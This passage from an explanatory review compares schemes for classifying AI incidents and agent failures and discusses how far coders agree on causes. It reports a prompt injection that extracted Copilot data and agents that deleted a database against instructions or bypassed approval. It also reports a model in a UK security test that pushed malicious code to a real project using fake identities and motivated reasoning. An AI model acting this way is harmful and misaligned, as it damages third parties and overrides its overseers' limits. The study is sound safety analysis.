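| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A faulty graphics processor makes a model produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers run too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | An upload tool accepts a badly formatted dataset |
| Customers' incorrect use | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overload the service |
| Operation error | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

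None of these categories covers the model itself. Invalid outputs were the main symptom in only 14.5% of incidents, and the researchers list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible causes. If a chatbot invented a court case, it would probably never become a high-severity incident at Microsoft, because the service would be running normally.

In February 2024, ChatGPT gave users nonsensical answers, which Stanley and Lettie classify as bad or unhelpful advice. Microsoft's engineers would look for a cause such as a faulty processor or a code bug, each of which needs a different repair.

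The two coders agreed very closely on root causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.930. However, Chen and colleagues labelled the incidents in several rounds and reported the agreement from the best one, so other coders would probably agree less.

In these records too, the first repair does not reliably indicate the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because it was often quicker to restore an earlier version or block a troublesome user.

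Many products combine a model with document search and other software. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) covers 150 incidents in such systems, 97 from open-source projects' public records and 53 from companies' anonymised reports. It includes only incidents with a documented root cause and sorts them into 23 failure modes by the boundary between components where the failure began.

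| Where the failure began | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 25.3% | The document index is out of date |
| Generation | 20.7% | The model hallucinates when given irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 19.3% | One slow tool holds up the whole system |
| Orchestration (coordinating the components) | 18.7% | Endless retries cost $2,400 over a weekend |
| Integration | 16.0% | Two components encode text differently |

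In one company's system, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. Nobody updated the part that processed users' questions, so the search began returning irrelevant documents. For nine days, the language model used these documents to write fluent answers, until a user complained. The answers would have looked like hallucinations to that user, but retraining the language model would not have fixed the search.

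Even this scheme has a category called "hallucination under noisy context", which accounts for 12 incidents (8%). Paul and Nandy place it under generation but say that generation failures often result from poor retrieval, so some of these incidents might belong under retrieval.

Their kappa of 0.84 is also hard to interpret, because they calculated it after two rounds of reconciling their codes. Outsiders cannot check the companies' reports. In one of the paper's examples, results were reportedly lost because a threshold changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programming languages. That explanation is probably incomplete, because standard floating-point arithmetic stores both as the same number. Systems that act over many steps without supervision can fail in further ways, which need their own categories.

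### Failures that set off no alarm

Engineers' records also depend on somebody noticing the fault. At Microsoft, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to how new the generative AI services were, as nearly half were still in development or preview. Many monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of service, and a monitor that measures speed and error rates will not detect a wrong answer that is fluent and arrives quickly.

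Paul and Nandy found that 51% of the incidents they studied involved silent degradation, in which outputs were wrong but every health check passed. Detecting these failures took an average of 4.2 days, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

Bajaj calls this problem "evaluation blindness." A system is failing, but every measurement in use looks the same as it would if the system were healthy. The blindness is "incidental" if a known check that nobody had installed would have detected the failure, and "structural" if no available signal could have detected it. Coders can justify recording a missing check only when the blindness is incidental.

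The accompanying scheme has six classes and 26 subclasses. It covers 36 real incidents, plus 14 that Bajaj composed from typical company failures and excluded from claims about frequency.

| Class | What goes wrong | Real incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance | Output breaks a law or policy, or creates a legal risk | 13 | 8 |
| Integration | Prompts, document search or tools fail around a working model | 10 | 4 |
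| Evaluation | Tests or monitoring give a false picture | 5 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | Servers or supporting services fail | 4 | 0 |
| Model drift | The model's behaviour changes without its user's knowledge | 4 | 2 |
| Operational | Alerts or emergency procedures are missing | 0 | – |

Evaluation failures are silent by definition, so they raise the overall share of silent incidents to 53%. Without them, the share is 45% (14 of 31). Although the collection is described as language model failures, it also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999.

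To test the classes, an engineer at Meta independently coded 20 incidents using only their descriptions and the class definitions. The engineer and Bajaj agreed on all 20 (kappa = 1.00). This is encouraging, but two coders who usually agree on 86% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20. Bajaj discloses that the engineer wrote an earlier paper on similar failures, which Bajaj cites. This connection doesn't invalidate the test, but people who think about failures in similar ways may agree more often than other coders would.

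The coders' agreement is also weak evidence that the classes identify causes. In two incidents involving invented legal advice or citations, both coders recognised hallucination as the mechanism but chose "safety and compliance" because of the legal consequences. They agreed, but they recorded something closer to a harm than a cause.

### Why engineers and journalists find different causes

Malicious use appears in 40% of the incidents that Li and colleagues coded from public reports, while the root causes in Microsoft's records are mostly hardware, settings and code. Much of this difference comes from how incidents enter the records. If someone uses a cloned voice to deceive a pensioner, the company running the voice generator may get no alert, because the software has worked. Newspapers rarely report a faulty processor that slows a service for an hour, although it is a serious problem for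 engineers.

The studies' categories also contribute to the difference, because Li and colleagues have no failure mode for infrastructure and Chen and colleagues have no root cause for malicious use. Another reason is that journalists don't have access to the engineers' logs.

A reader of public reports could easily get the false impression that operational failures hardly ever happen. Bajaj found no public incident documented well enough to include in that class, whereas Microsoft attributed 12.7% of its serious incidents to operation errors. The categories differ somewhat, because Microsoft's covers mistakes by staff rather than missing procedures.

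A company running a chatbot will learn more about what is likely to break from engineers' records than from news reports. News reports are more useful to regulators concerned about harm to third parties, although Li and colleagues warn that the press may over-report deepfakes and under-report design faults. Averaging the shares from the two sources would not correct the bias in either, because the sources cover different kinds of event.

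### When the system did what its user asked

The 198 incidents of malicious use largely involved deepfakes, such as fake sexual images and impersonations of company executives. Li and colleagues count these as failures, even though the generators mostly worked as intended, because their definition of a failure mode includes what users do.

A failure code may still apply to the developer's safeguards, for example when a user gets around a block on sexual images of real people. If the developer never tried to block such images, the relevant cause is a decision about design or release. When Li and colleagues knew which tool had produced fake nude images, it was based on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Adding a safeguard to the next version of such a model would not change the copies people already have.

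The choice of code also depends on whose request the system followed. A Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new car for one dollar after a user instructed it to agree with anything. It followed the user's instruction but acted against the dealer's purpose in installing it, so a failure code is appropriate.

A codebook could handle these cases with separate fields for technical mechanism and safeguards. Coders could enter "none, worked as the user intended" for the mechanism, as distinct from "unknown". They could enter "absent", "bypassed", "failed" or "unknown" for the safeguards. The safeguards field for the fake advertisements using Fernanda Montenegro's voice should stay "unknown" unless somebody identifies the generator and establishes what its developer tried to block.

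Keeping these incidents separate also makes trends easier to interpret. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's incident timeline, video, voice and image generators now account for around half of reported incidents. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but the number of these failures may still have risen. For example, if technical failures rose from 50 to 60 while all incidents doubled from 100 to 200, their share would fall from 50% to 30%.

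## How are the failures of AI agents classified?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting on the world over many steps, with little human involvement between them. A chatbot asked about a refund writes an answer, whereas an agent might look up the order, issue the refund and email the customer. The agent acts through tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, and the result of each action becomes part of the input to the next step.

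The first error is hard to locate because a mistake at step 4 changes what the agent reads and does afterwards. By step 60 there may be a dozen wrong actions, most of them sensible responses to earlier ones. The harm may also appear far from the error. Lovable's coding agent wrote a login check with reversed logic, which admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went into use with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026).

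### System, context and cognition

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, divides the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent and stay the same wherever people use it. Contextual factors belong to a particular task or setting. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. They lead most directly to the harm, but they arise because of system and contextual factors.

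| Type | Class | Specific factors |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data | Poisoned; false or misleading; useful for misuse; sensitive; missing a topic |
| | Feedback | Rewards a poor proxy, such as human approval; sets the wrong trade-off between goals; poisoned |
| | Learning methods | Model memorises what it should not; forgets something crucial; draws undesirable inferences; learns a wrong goal or behaviour; does not learn the intended one robustly |
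| | System prompt | Leaves too much unspecified; accidentally encourages bad behaviour |
| | Scaffolding | Does not work as intended; works but is ineffective |
| Context | Information | Inaccessible; nonexistent; poor in quality; open to malicious inputs; includes sensitive data |
| | Tools | Unavailable or incompatible; malfunctioning; impossible to monitor for errors; vulnerable to attack |
| | Task definition | Unclear instructions; tight limits on time or other resources; conflicting instructions |
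| Cognition | Observation | Agent expects the wrong information; misses what is relevant; attends to what is irrelevant; cannot hold enough in memory |
| | Understanding | Draws conclusions from too little information; from misleading information; from incorrect assumptions; misinterprets information |
| | Decision-making | Misreads what people intended; chooses or ranks goals wrongly; loses track of a goal; considers unworkable plans; considers too few alternatives; judges options by the wrong criteria |
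| | Action execution | Does not act; does not respond to signs of error; carries out an action incorrectly |

Scaffolding is the ordinary code around a model that assembles its inputs and passes its outputs to tools.

The four cognitive classes follow the order in which an agent works. Suppose a coding agent has to add card payments to a website. Overlooking an existing part of the code and planning a duplicate is an observation error. Not realising that subscriptions need recurring billing is an error of understanding. Building its own card form instead of using the payment company's safer one is a decision error, and leaving out the code for handling failed payments is an execution error.

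Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe observable flaws in behaviour and do not imply that an agent has a human-like mind. Many agents write out a "chain of thought" before they act, and coders can check it for a false assumption or a bad plan. But this written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

### Coding a prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an attacker to extract confidential data by sending an email, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it, so it was probably a hazard rather than an incident by the OECD's definitions. The framework covers both hazards and incidents.

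At the system level, Copilot's scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output. At the contextual level, the attacker had placed instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read. It is unclear which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a request by its user (an error of understanding), or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway (a decision error). Public advisories don't show which of these happened, but the model's reasoning traces might.

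Each level suggests a fix by a different party. Microsoft can improve the filters, while a company using an agent can restrict which emails or websites it reads. Coding only the cognitive error would hide both options.

Some factors fit two classes. An agent's reward function is part of the system, but it also encodes a goal that comes from the task. Ezell and colleagues tell analysts to put such a factor in the class that best helps them find a remedy, or in both. A misspecified reward could therefore be a system factor if the remedy is to redesign the reward, or a contextual factor if the remedy is to state the goal more clearly.

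This rule is sensible for investigating one incident but less suitable for a database, because a coder advising developers and a coder advising their customers could both follow it correctly and enter different labels. The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak but doesn't test whether coders agree. The framework also has no class for managers' decisions, which the upper levels of HFACS cover.

### Schemes built from recorded failures

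Other researchers have derived their categories from large collections of failures. Cemri and colleagues' MAST (2025) classifies failures in teams of language-model agents and is based on execution traces, step-by-step records of what the agents did. It has 14 failure modes in three categories: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work or stop at the right time.

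In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) wanted a scheme that also covered single agents and the software around them. They collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss its faults. By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

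Their scheme has 65 types of failure, and coders give each failure three further labels:

- **Source:** the agent, outside conditions, or both.
- **Stage:** the underlying model and its training, interpreting the goal, planning, execution, or the final response.
- **Capability:** perception, learning, reasoning, actuation (carrying out actions), self-regulation, or interaction with people and other agents.

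Keeping these labels separate helps distinguish failures that look alike. If an agent calls a tool with an invented argument, or calls it correctly while the tool is out of service, the user sees the same failed call. Both failures belong under execution and actuation, but they have different source labels. Of the 1,189 GitHub failures with complete labels, 771 have that combination of stage and capability, and 61% of the 771 came from outside the agent, so improving the model would not have fixed them.

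To locate the first error, coders record the stage at which the fault arose if the evidence shows it, and otherwise the stage at which it first became visible. The fallback is practical, but it probably favours the execution stage, since a failed action tends to produce an error message and a bad plan often doesn't. Execution accounts for 77.3% of failures from GitHub and 30.7% of those from papers. Li, Bahsoon and Chen warn that this difference may reflect what each source makes visible.

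Coders attributed only ten GitHub failures to the agent and outside conditions together, which is surprisingly few for systems with so many interacting parts. The researchers had split each record into single faults before labelling it, which may have separated causes that produced a failure only in combination.

In a pilot, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers then refined the rules, and a second person labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 from papers without seeing the original labels. This time agreement was moderate to good, with kappa ranging from 0.61 to 0.79 across the four kinds of label.

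### Failures between agents and people

Wang and colleagues classify what went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They coded 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and could assign more than one failure mode to each incident.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| During interaction | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 |
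| | People can't tell where information came from | 224 |
| | People can't see what the agent is doing | 38 |
| | People can't easily pause or constrain it | 81 |
| | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices before the error affects later actions or people | 152 |
| | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 |
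| | Nobody can undo or remedy the result | 42 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 56 |
| | Permission for one purpose extends to others | 44 |
| | People become dependent on the agent | 54 |

The researchers revised the list over more than sixteen rounds. They split a failure mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, which is why "too late to stop it" and "an attempt to stop it fails" are separate. Two coders then independently labelled 139 incidents, and their agreement (kappa) on the modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

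The reports contained enough detail to identify these 12 modes. The researchers also wanted to record whether an agent needed approval, ran in the background or was limited in what it could do, but the reports rarely gave this information consistently. The researchers therefore used only two levels of autonomy. They placed 453 incidents in the lower level, which includes many chatbots and voice assistants that would not count as agents under a stricter definition.

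Many of the modes explain why people could not prevent or limit the harm rather than why the agent went wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The fourth mode in the table, "insufficient control", fits this incident but doesn't explain why the agent disregarded the instruction.

In other cases, the label comes closer to describing a mechanism. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. It bypassed the two-person approval that such changes normally required and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The label for this incident, "overextension of delegated authority", identifies the permissions as what Amazon needed to change.

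### Failures in tests and incidents in the world

When an agent fails a benchmark task, nobody is harmed, and researchers know what it was supposed to do, have a full record of its steps and can run it again. An incident affects people or property outside a test, and outsiders may have only a news story about it. Many failures reported on GitHub fall between the two, because they involve software in real use but may have taken up no more than an afternoon of a programmer's time.

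Traces are therefore better evidence of the mechanism than incidents are, though incidents better show what users could have done. Wang and colleagues point out that agent safety benchmarks fix the user's role and test only whether the model behaved safely. Such a test could not reveal that a product lacks a way to stop the agent. Adding benchmark failures to a count of incidents would also make the total depend on how many tests researchers chose to run.

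An agent's failures during a test can have effects outside it. In July 2026, agents in a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, took action against real people and organisations.

### The AISI testing incident

The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as was then its normal practice. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world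 harm.

AISI had the agents' full records, so a coder can fill in much of the framework by Ezell and colleagues:

| Type | Possible factors | Evidence in August |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training did not reliably teach the model to respect limits | Only the behaviour itself |
| Context | Open internet access; no instruction to avoid using it against people; in some runs, a faulty prompt implying that no permitted solution existed | AISI's records of the test |
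| Cognition | The model wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, or put the task ahead of the harm | The model's written reasoning, which AISI called a mixed picture |

The faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also took unauthorised actions in some runs where it had the information it needed. The table has no natural place for two of AISI's shortcomings. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

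The two cognitive explanations call for different remedies. If the model lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, clearer information should have prevented the attack, but if it would have attacked anyway, prevention requires a firmer restriction or different training. The August report could not determine which explanation was correct.

### Testing a cause by replay

Replaying a failed run with a change can test such explanations. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses of failed agent runs this way. The investigator names one step and proposes a better action. The replay restores the environment to its exact state before that step, substitutes the new action and lets the agent continue on its own. The score is the share of repeated replays in which the agent completes the task.

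A high score shows that the new action would have been enough to make the run succeed, but not that the named step contained the first error. If an agent misreads its instructions at step 3 but could still recover by checking them at step 20, replay can identify step 20 as a chance to catch the earlier error.

AISI could not restore the real maintainer to an earlier state, so it replayed the incident with simulated responses and no internet connection. The replay, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), started when the model was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model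 continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the permitted scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. Missing information therefore does not fully explain the failure, although a coder who saw only the original transcript could reasonably have chosen it as the cause.

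The replays don't rule out every error of understanding, because Mythos 5 still sometimes described the maintainer as simulated after the edits. Its arguments for this were often poor. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on, which they call "motivated reasoning". In the framework's terms, "misinterprets information" and "ranks goals wrongly" both remain plausible, and the model may have misinterpreted the information because it ranked its goals wrongly.

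When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued much less often, in only 3 of 25 samples. This is evidence that the missing instruction contributed to the failure, and adding an instruction is much easier than retraining the model. But the instruction did not always work, so AISI is right to want technical barriers as well.

Models sometimes recognise that a replay is a simulation, which could make them more willing to attack. For this reason, the researchers left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the replays. They also had little information about how Anthropic had trained Mythos 5, so their suggestion that training had favoured completing tasks is only a hypothesis.

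Anthropic's early public comments were about the testing as much as the model. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that Anthropic said in August the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating agents safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) then examined the model and counted unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

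Anthropic had already studied four similar incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. False information was therefore a contextual factor in those incidents, whereas AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Even so, Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a task. Because the same pattern appeared under different conditions, AISI's set-up is less likely to have been the only cause.

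A coder should still mark training as only a potential cause, even though newer models behaved better. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could awareness of the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of samples, and Anthropic's later models did so much more often. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two.

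## How well do coders agree, and what does finer detail cost?

Even investigators with an agent's full records can disagree about causes, as AISI and Anthropic did. Coders who work from news reports have much less evidence, so two of them can easily assign different causes to the same incident. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking people to code the same incidents independently and then comparing the labels.

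### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of incidents to which both coders gave the same label. It doesn't correct for chance, so two coders who chose between two labels by tossing coins would still agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two coders would match if they assigned labels at random, with each coder using each label as often as they actually did. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each label and adding the results gives this figure. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

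Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead, and equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It pools all the coders' labels to calculate the disagreement expected by chance, so it can handle any number of coders, including some who skipped incidents. When two coders both label every incident, alpha is usually very close to kappa.

By convention, a kappa above 0.6 indicates "substantial" agreement, an alpha of at least 0.8 is reliable, and an alpha of at least 0.667 is enough for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and don't depend on how the labels will be used.

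### When 96% agreement is no better than chance

Suppose two coders classify 100 incidents by timing. Both label the same 96 incidents "post-deployment", and each labels two of the other four "pre-deployment" while the other coder labels them "post-deployment". They agree on 96% of incidents. But each coder used "post-deployment" 98 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about −0.02.

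The two coders disagreed on all four incidents that either of them called pre-deployment, the only incidents on which the facet could have added information. This doesn't mean they were careless. The MIT timing facet, with its 98/2 split, could have the same problem.

Kappa is also unstable when one label is so rare. If both coders had chosen "pre-deployment" for two of the four disputed incidents and still disagreed on the other two, kappa would be 0.66. A reliability test for a facet with a rare label therefore needs extra incidents of that kind, and the researchers should publish the full table of both coders' labels.

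### What merging two categories gains and loses

In a second example, two coders sort 100 incidents into A1 (too little training data), A2 (unrepresentative training data) and B (a software bug).

| First coder | Second coder: A1 | Second coder: A2 | Second coder: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| A2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 20 |

The coders agree on 70 of the 100 incidents. Each coder used A1 45 times, A2 30 times and B 25 times, so expected agreement is 0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.355. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.355) / (1 − 0.355) = 0.53.

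If the researchers merge A1 and A2 into a single category, A, the coders agree on 90 incidents. Expected agreement rises to 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and kappa rises to 0.275 / 0.375, or 0.73. Kappa is higher because the 20 disagreements between A1 and A2 no longer count, even though the coders read the incidents no more carefully.

The merger also removes the distinction between A1 and A2 for 50 incidents on which the coders had agreed. Users of the merged labels can tell that the data was at fault, but not whether to collect more of it or make it more representative. One coder's label gives 0.53 bits of information about the other's before the merger and 0.37 bits after it. Kappa rises despite this loss, so a scheme with few categories can look more reliable simply because its coders have fewer distinctions to make.

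### Two annotators for every incident

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, had two annotators independently classify each incident it coded under its harm scheme, then used peer review and random spot checks. The AI Incident Database lists individual annotators' classifications as separate public schemes, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, so outsiders can compare annotators field by field. If annotators corrected their entries after peer review, this comparison would overstate how often they initially agreed. The combined totals in the database's *CSETv1 Charts* show, for example, 43 incidents of differential treatment by race, but not how many of those were disputed.

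Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, describe what CSET learned from a year of annotating about 100 incidents. They wanted categories detailed enough to capture how incidents vary but broad enough to group similar ones. They separated tangible from intangible harm because different people identify tangible harm more consistently. Anyone can verify a broken arm. If a child watches a violent video, an observer may see tears but not the psychological harm itself, which could occur without them.

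Most technical causes are at least as hard to observe as psychological harm, so coders will probably agree less about causes than about injuries, even with an equally good codebook.

CSET repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it. Questions about an incident's setting helped by directing annotators to the essential details. Some of the remaining variation came from annotators' different cultural and personal experiences, which definitions cannot standardise.

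Some problems were simpler, such as a contradictory definition in the published codebook. One field asks whether an incident was a developer's test in operational conditions, but its definition requires both "Yes" and "No" for a test in controlled conditions, apparently because somebody copied the wording from the field above. Two careful annotators could follow it and give opposite answers. Proofreading would fix this and takes much less work than training annotators.

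### Broad levels and fine codes in HFACS

Reliability studies of HFACS, the aviation scheme for human and organisational causes, are more useful here because they report agreement at several levels of detail. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, gave 125 safety professionals 95 short descriptions of causes from real accidents, five for each of the scheme's 19 categories.

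| Level | Alpha for the level | Range of alphas for its categories |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | 0.82 | 0.46–0.76 |
| Preconditions | 0.80 | 0.63–0.82 |
| Supervision | 0.73 | 0.49–0.82 |
| Organisational influences | 0.80 | 0.62–0.80 |

Overall, alpha was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories. If the professionals used each category about as often as the answer key did, these figures correspond to raw agreement of about 85% and 69%. The lowest alpha, 0.46, was for decision errors.

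Some descriptions contained more than one cause. In one, an electrical operator "got distracted by an external noise and forgot to take readings". Most coders chose an error of skill, but many chose the physical environment because of the noise, or the operator's mental state because of the distraction. All three choices are reasonable. The coders needed a rule about which cause to record, or permission to record several.

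Coders are more consistent with themselves than with one another. Cotter and Yesilbas (2018), in *An attribute agreement analysis method for HFACS inter-rater reliability assessment*, found that individual raters repeated their earlier codes 79% to 93% of the time, while agreement between raters was only 53%. This was a pilot study, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences in how people understand the categories, which asking coders to be more careful would not remove.

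The US military's version of HFACS added a third layer of much finer codes. *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense* (O'Connor, 2008) tested the 147 codes then in that version with 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers. After two hours of practice, each aviator used the codes on one of two real accidents.

O'Connor treated each code as a yes-or-no choice and measured agreement with a formula roughly equal to 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of aviators who chose the code. The result is 0 if half of them chose it and 1 if all or none did. O'Connor counted 0.6 as acceptable, which requires at least 89% of the aviators to make the same choice.

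At least half the aviators chose each of seven codes for the first accident and ten for the second. Agreement did not reach 0.6 on any of these 17 choices. Among the codes that most aviators rejected, agreement reached 0.6 on 72% for the first accident and 88% for the second. Many of those rejections were easy, because a coder can dismiss 35 codes at once if weather, equipment and medical conditions clearly played no part in an accident. As with the timing facet, easy decisions can raise the average agreement.

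The fine codes also overlapped. "Overconfidence" and "complacency" were separate codes, although the definition of complacency mentioned an attitude of overconfidence. O'Connor thought the military could cut the number of codes by at least a third. Version 8.0 has 101 codes, 31% fewer.

### Is HFACS reliable?

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter that the review had accepted overall figures that were inflated by rejected codes. By Burnham's count, five of the six studies that specifically examined reliability had found HFACS unreliable. The Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because the military version was unreliable.

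Shappell, one of the developers of HFACS, replied that the fine codes are not part of the original scheme, which has only the four levels and their categories. Shappell thought it would have been wiser to reduce the 147 codes than to discard the whole framework.

Burnham is right about the inflated figures, and Shappell is right that poor agreement on fine codes doesn't discredit the broad levels. But coding at the middle layer is less reliable than Shappell's reply suggests. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), a study of military air traffic control, Olsen found that air traffic controllers agreed on HFACS categories only 36% of the time and human factors specialists 35%, so expertise in either field made little difference.

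Differences in study conditions probably explain much of the gap. Olsen's coders taught themselves from a workbook. Ergai's coders had two days of training from the scheme's developers and classified short statements that the researchers had chosen for clarity. People who code AI incidents seldom have that much training, and they have to find the cause in a news article before they can classify it. An alpha of 0.67 for 19 categories is therefore more likely to be an upper limit than a typical result for AI incidents.

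### Coders can agree and be wrong

O'Connor also compared the aviators' choices with those of two experts, who had settled on 21 codes for the first accident and 26 for the second. For the first accident, the aviators matched the experts significantly more often than chance on only six codes and differed from them significantly more often than chance on eight. For the second, the figures were nine and nine.

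The experts' codes for the first accident included "directed violation", which means that a supervisor had somebody break the rules. About 90% of the aviators left it out, which was enough agreement to pass O'Connor's test even though those aviators were wrong by the experts' standard. The experts also worked from a summary, so they may have been wrong instead, and the aviators' agreement doesn't show which group was right.

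Coders of AI incidents can make the same mistake because they read the same articles, and GMF coders may all follow the same earlier guess. According to the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, the database records public allegations and does not settle every factual claim, so two coders may agree about what a lawsuit alleges before anyone has tested the allegation.

Reconciliation hides the coders' disagreements from anyone who sees only the final labels. If the coders in the A1, A2 and B example discuss their 30 disagreements until they settle each one, the final dataset will have 100 agreed labels. Many will be better than the originals, but they won't show that 30 were in doubt or that two-thirds of those involved A1 and A2. Researchers should calculate agreement before any discussion and keep both coders' first labels next to the final one.

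### What the remedies cost

Six remedies are in common use. The table starts with the cheapest.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" values | Fewer incidents with a usable cause | Coders may differ on how much evidence is enough |
| Nested codes | Designing the hierarchy | Confusion between different branches |
| Decision rules | Testing and rewriting | A bad rule makes everyone wrong in the same way |
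| Multiple labels | More time per incident, and totals above 100% | Coders may differ on how many causes to list |
| Training | Hours for every new coder | Categories that overlap |
| Adjudication | A second coder for every incident, and often a third | Mistakes that both coders share |

CSET's codebook tells annotators that they will probably lack the information to name a system's technical methods, and to enter "unclear" when they do. That is honest, but two annotators who both enter "unclear" count as agreeing, so a field could have an excellent kappa and contain almost no information. Researchers should report the share of unknowns alongside kappa, and recalculate agreement using only the incidents for which both annotators gave a definite cause.

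With nested codes, coders in the worked example would enter A first and add A1 or A2 only if the reports supported it. Researchers could keep the 50 agreed labels and report separate figures for each layer. Among the 70 incidents that both coders placed in A, kappa for the choice between A1 and A2 is only 0.42, so users should treat that distinction with caution. Nesting would not have helped classify the health-care score that predicted cost, because the doubt was whether the problem lay in data or specification, which would normally be separate branches.

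**Decision rules.** *Assessing the impact of human error factors on railway accident severity*, a study of Korean accident reports, gives examples of findings for each of its categories. For example, if investigators name a station manager's breach of operating rules as a cause, coders mark a failure of supervision. These rules work well when investigators have already stated the causes. For most AI incidents, the rules would also have to cover what coders may infer.

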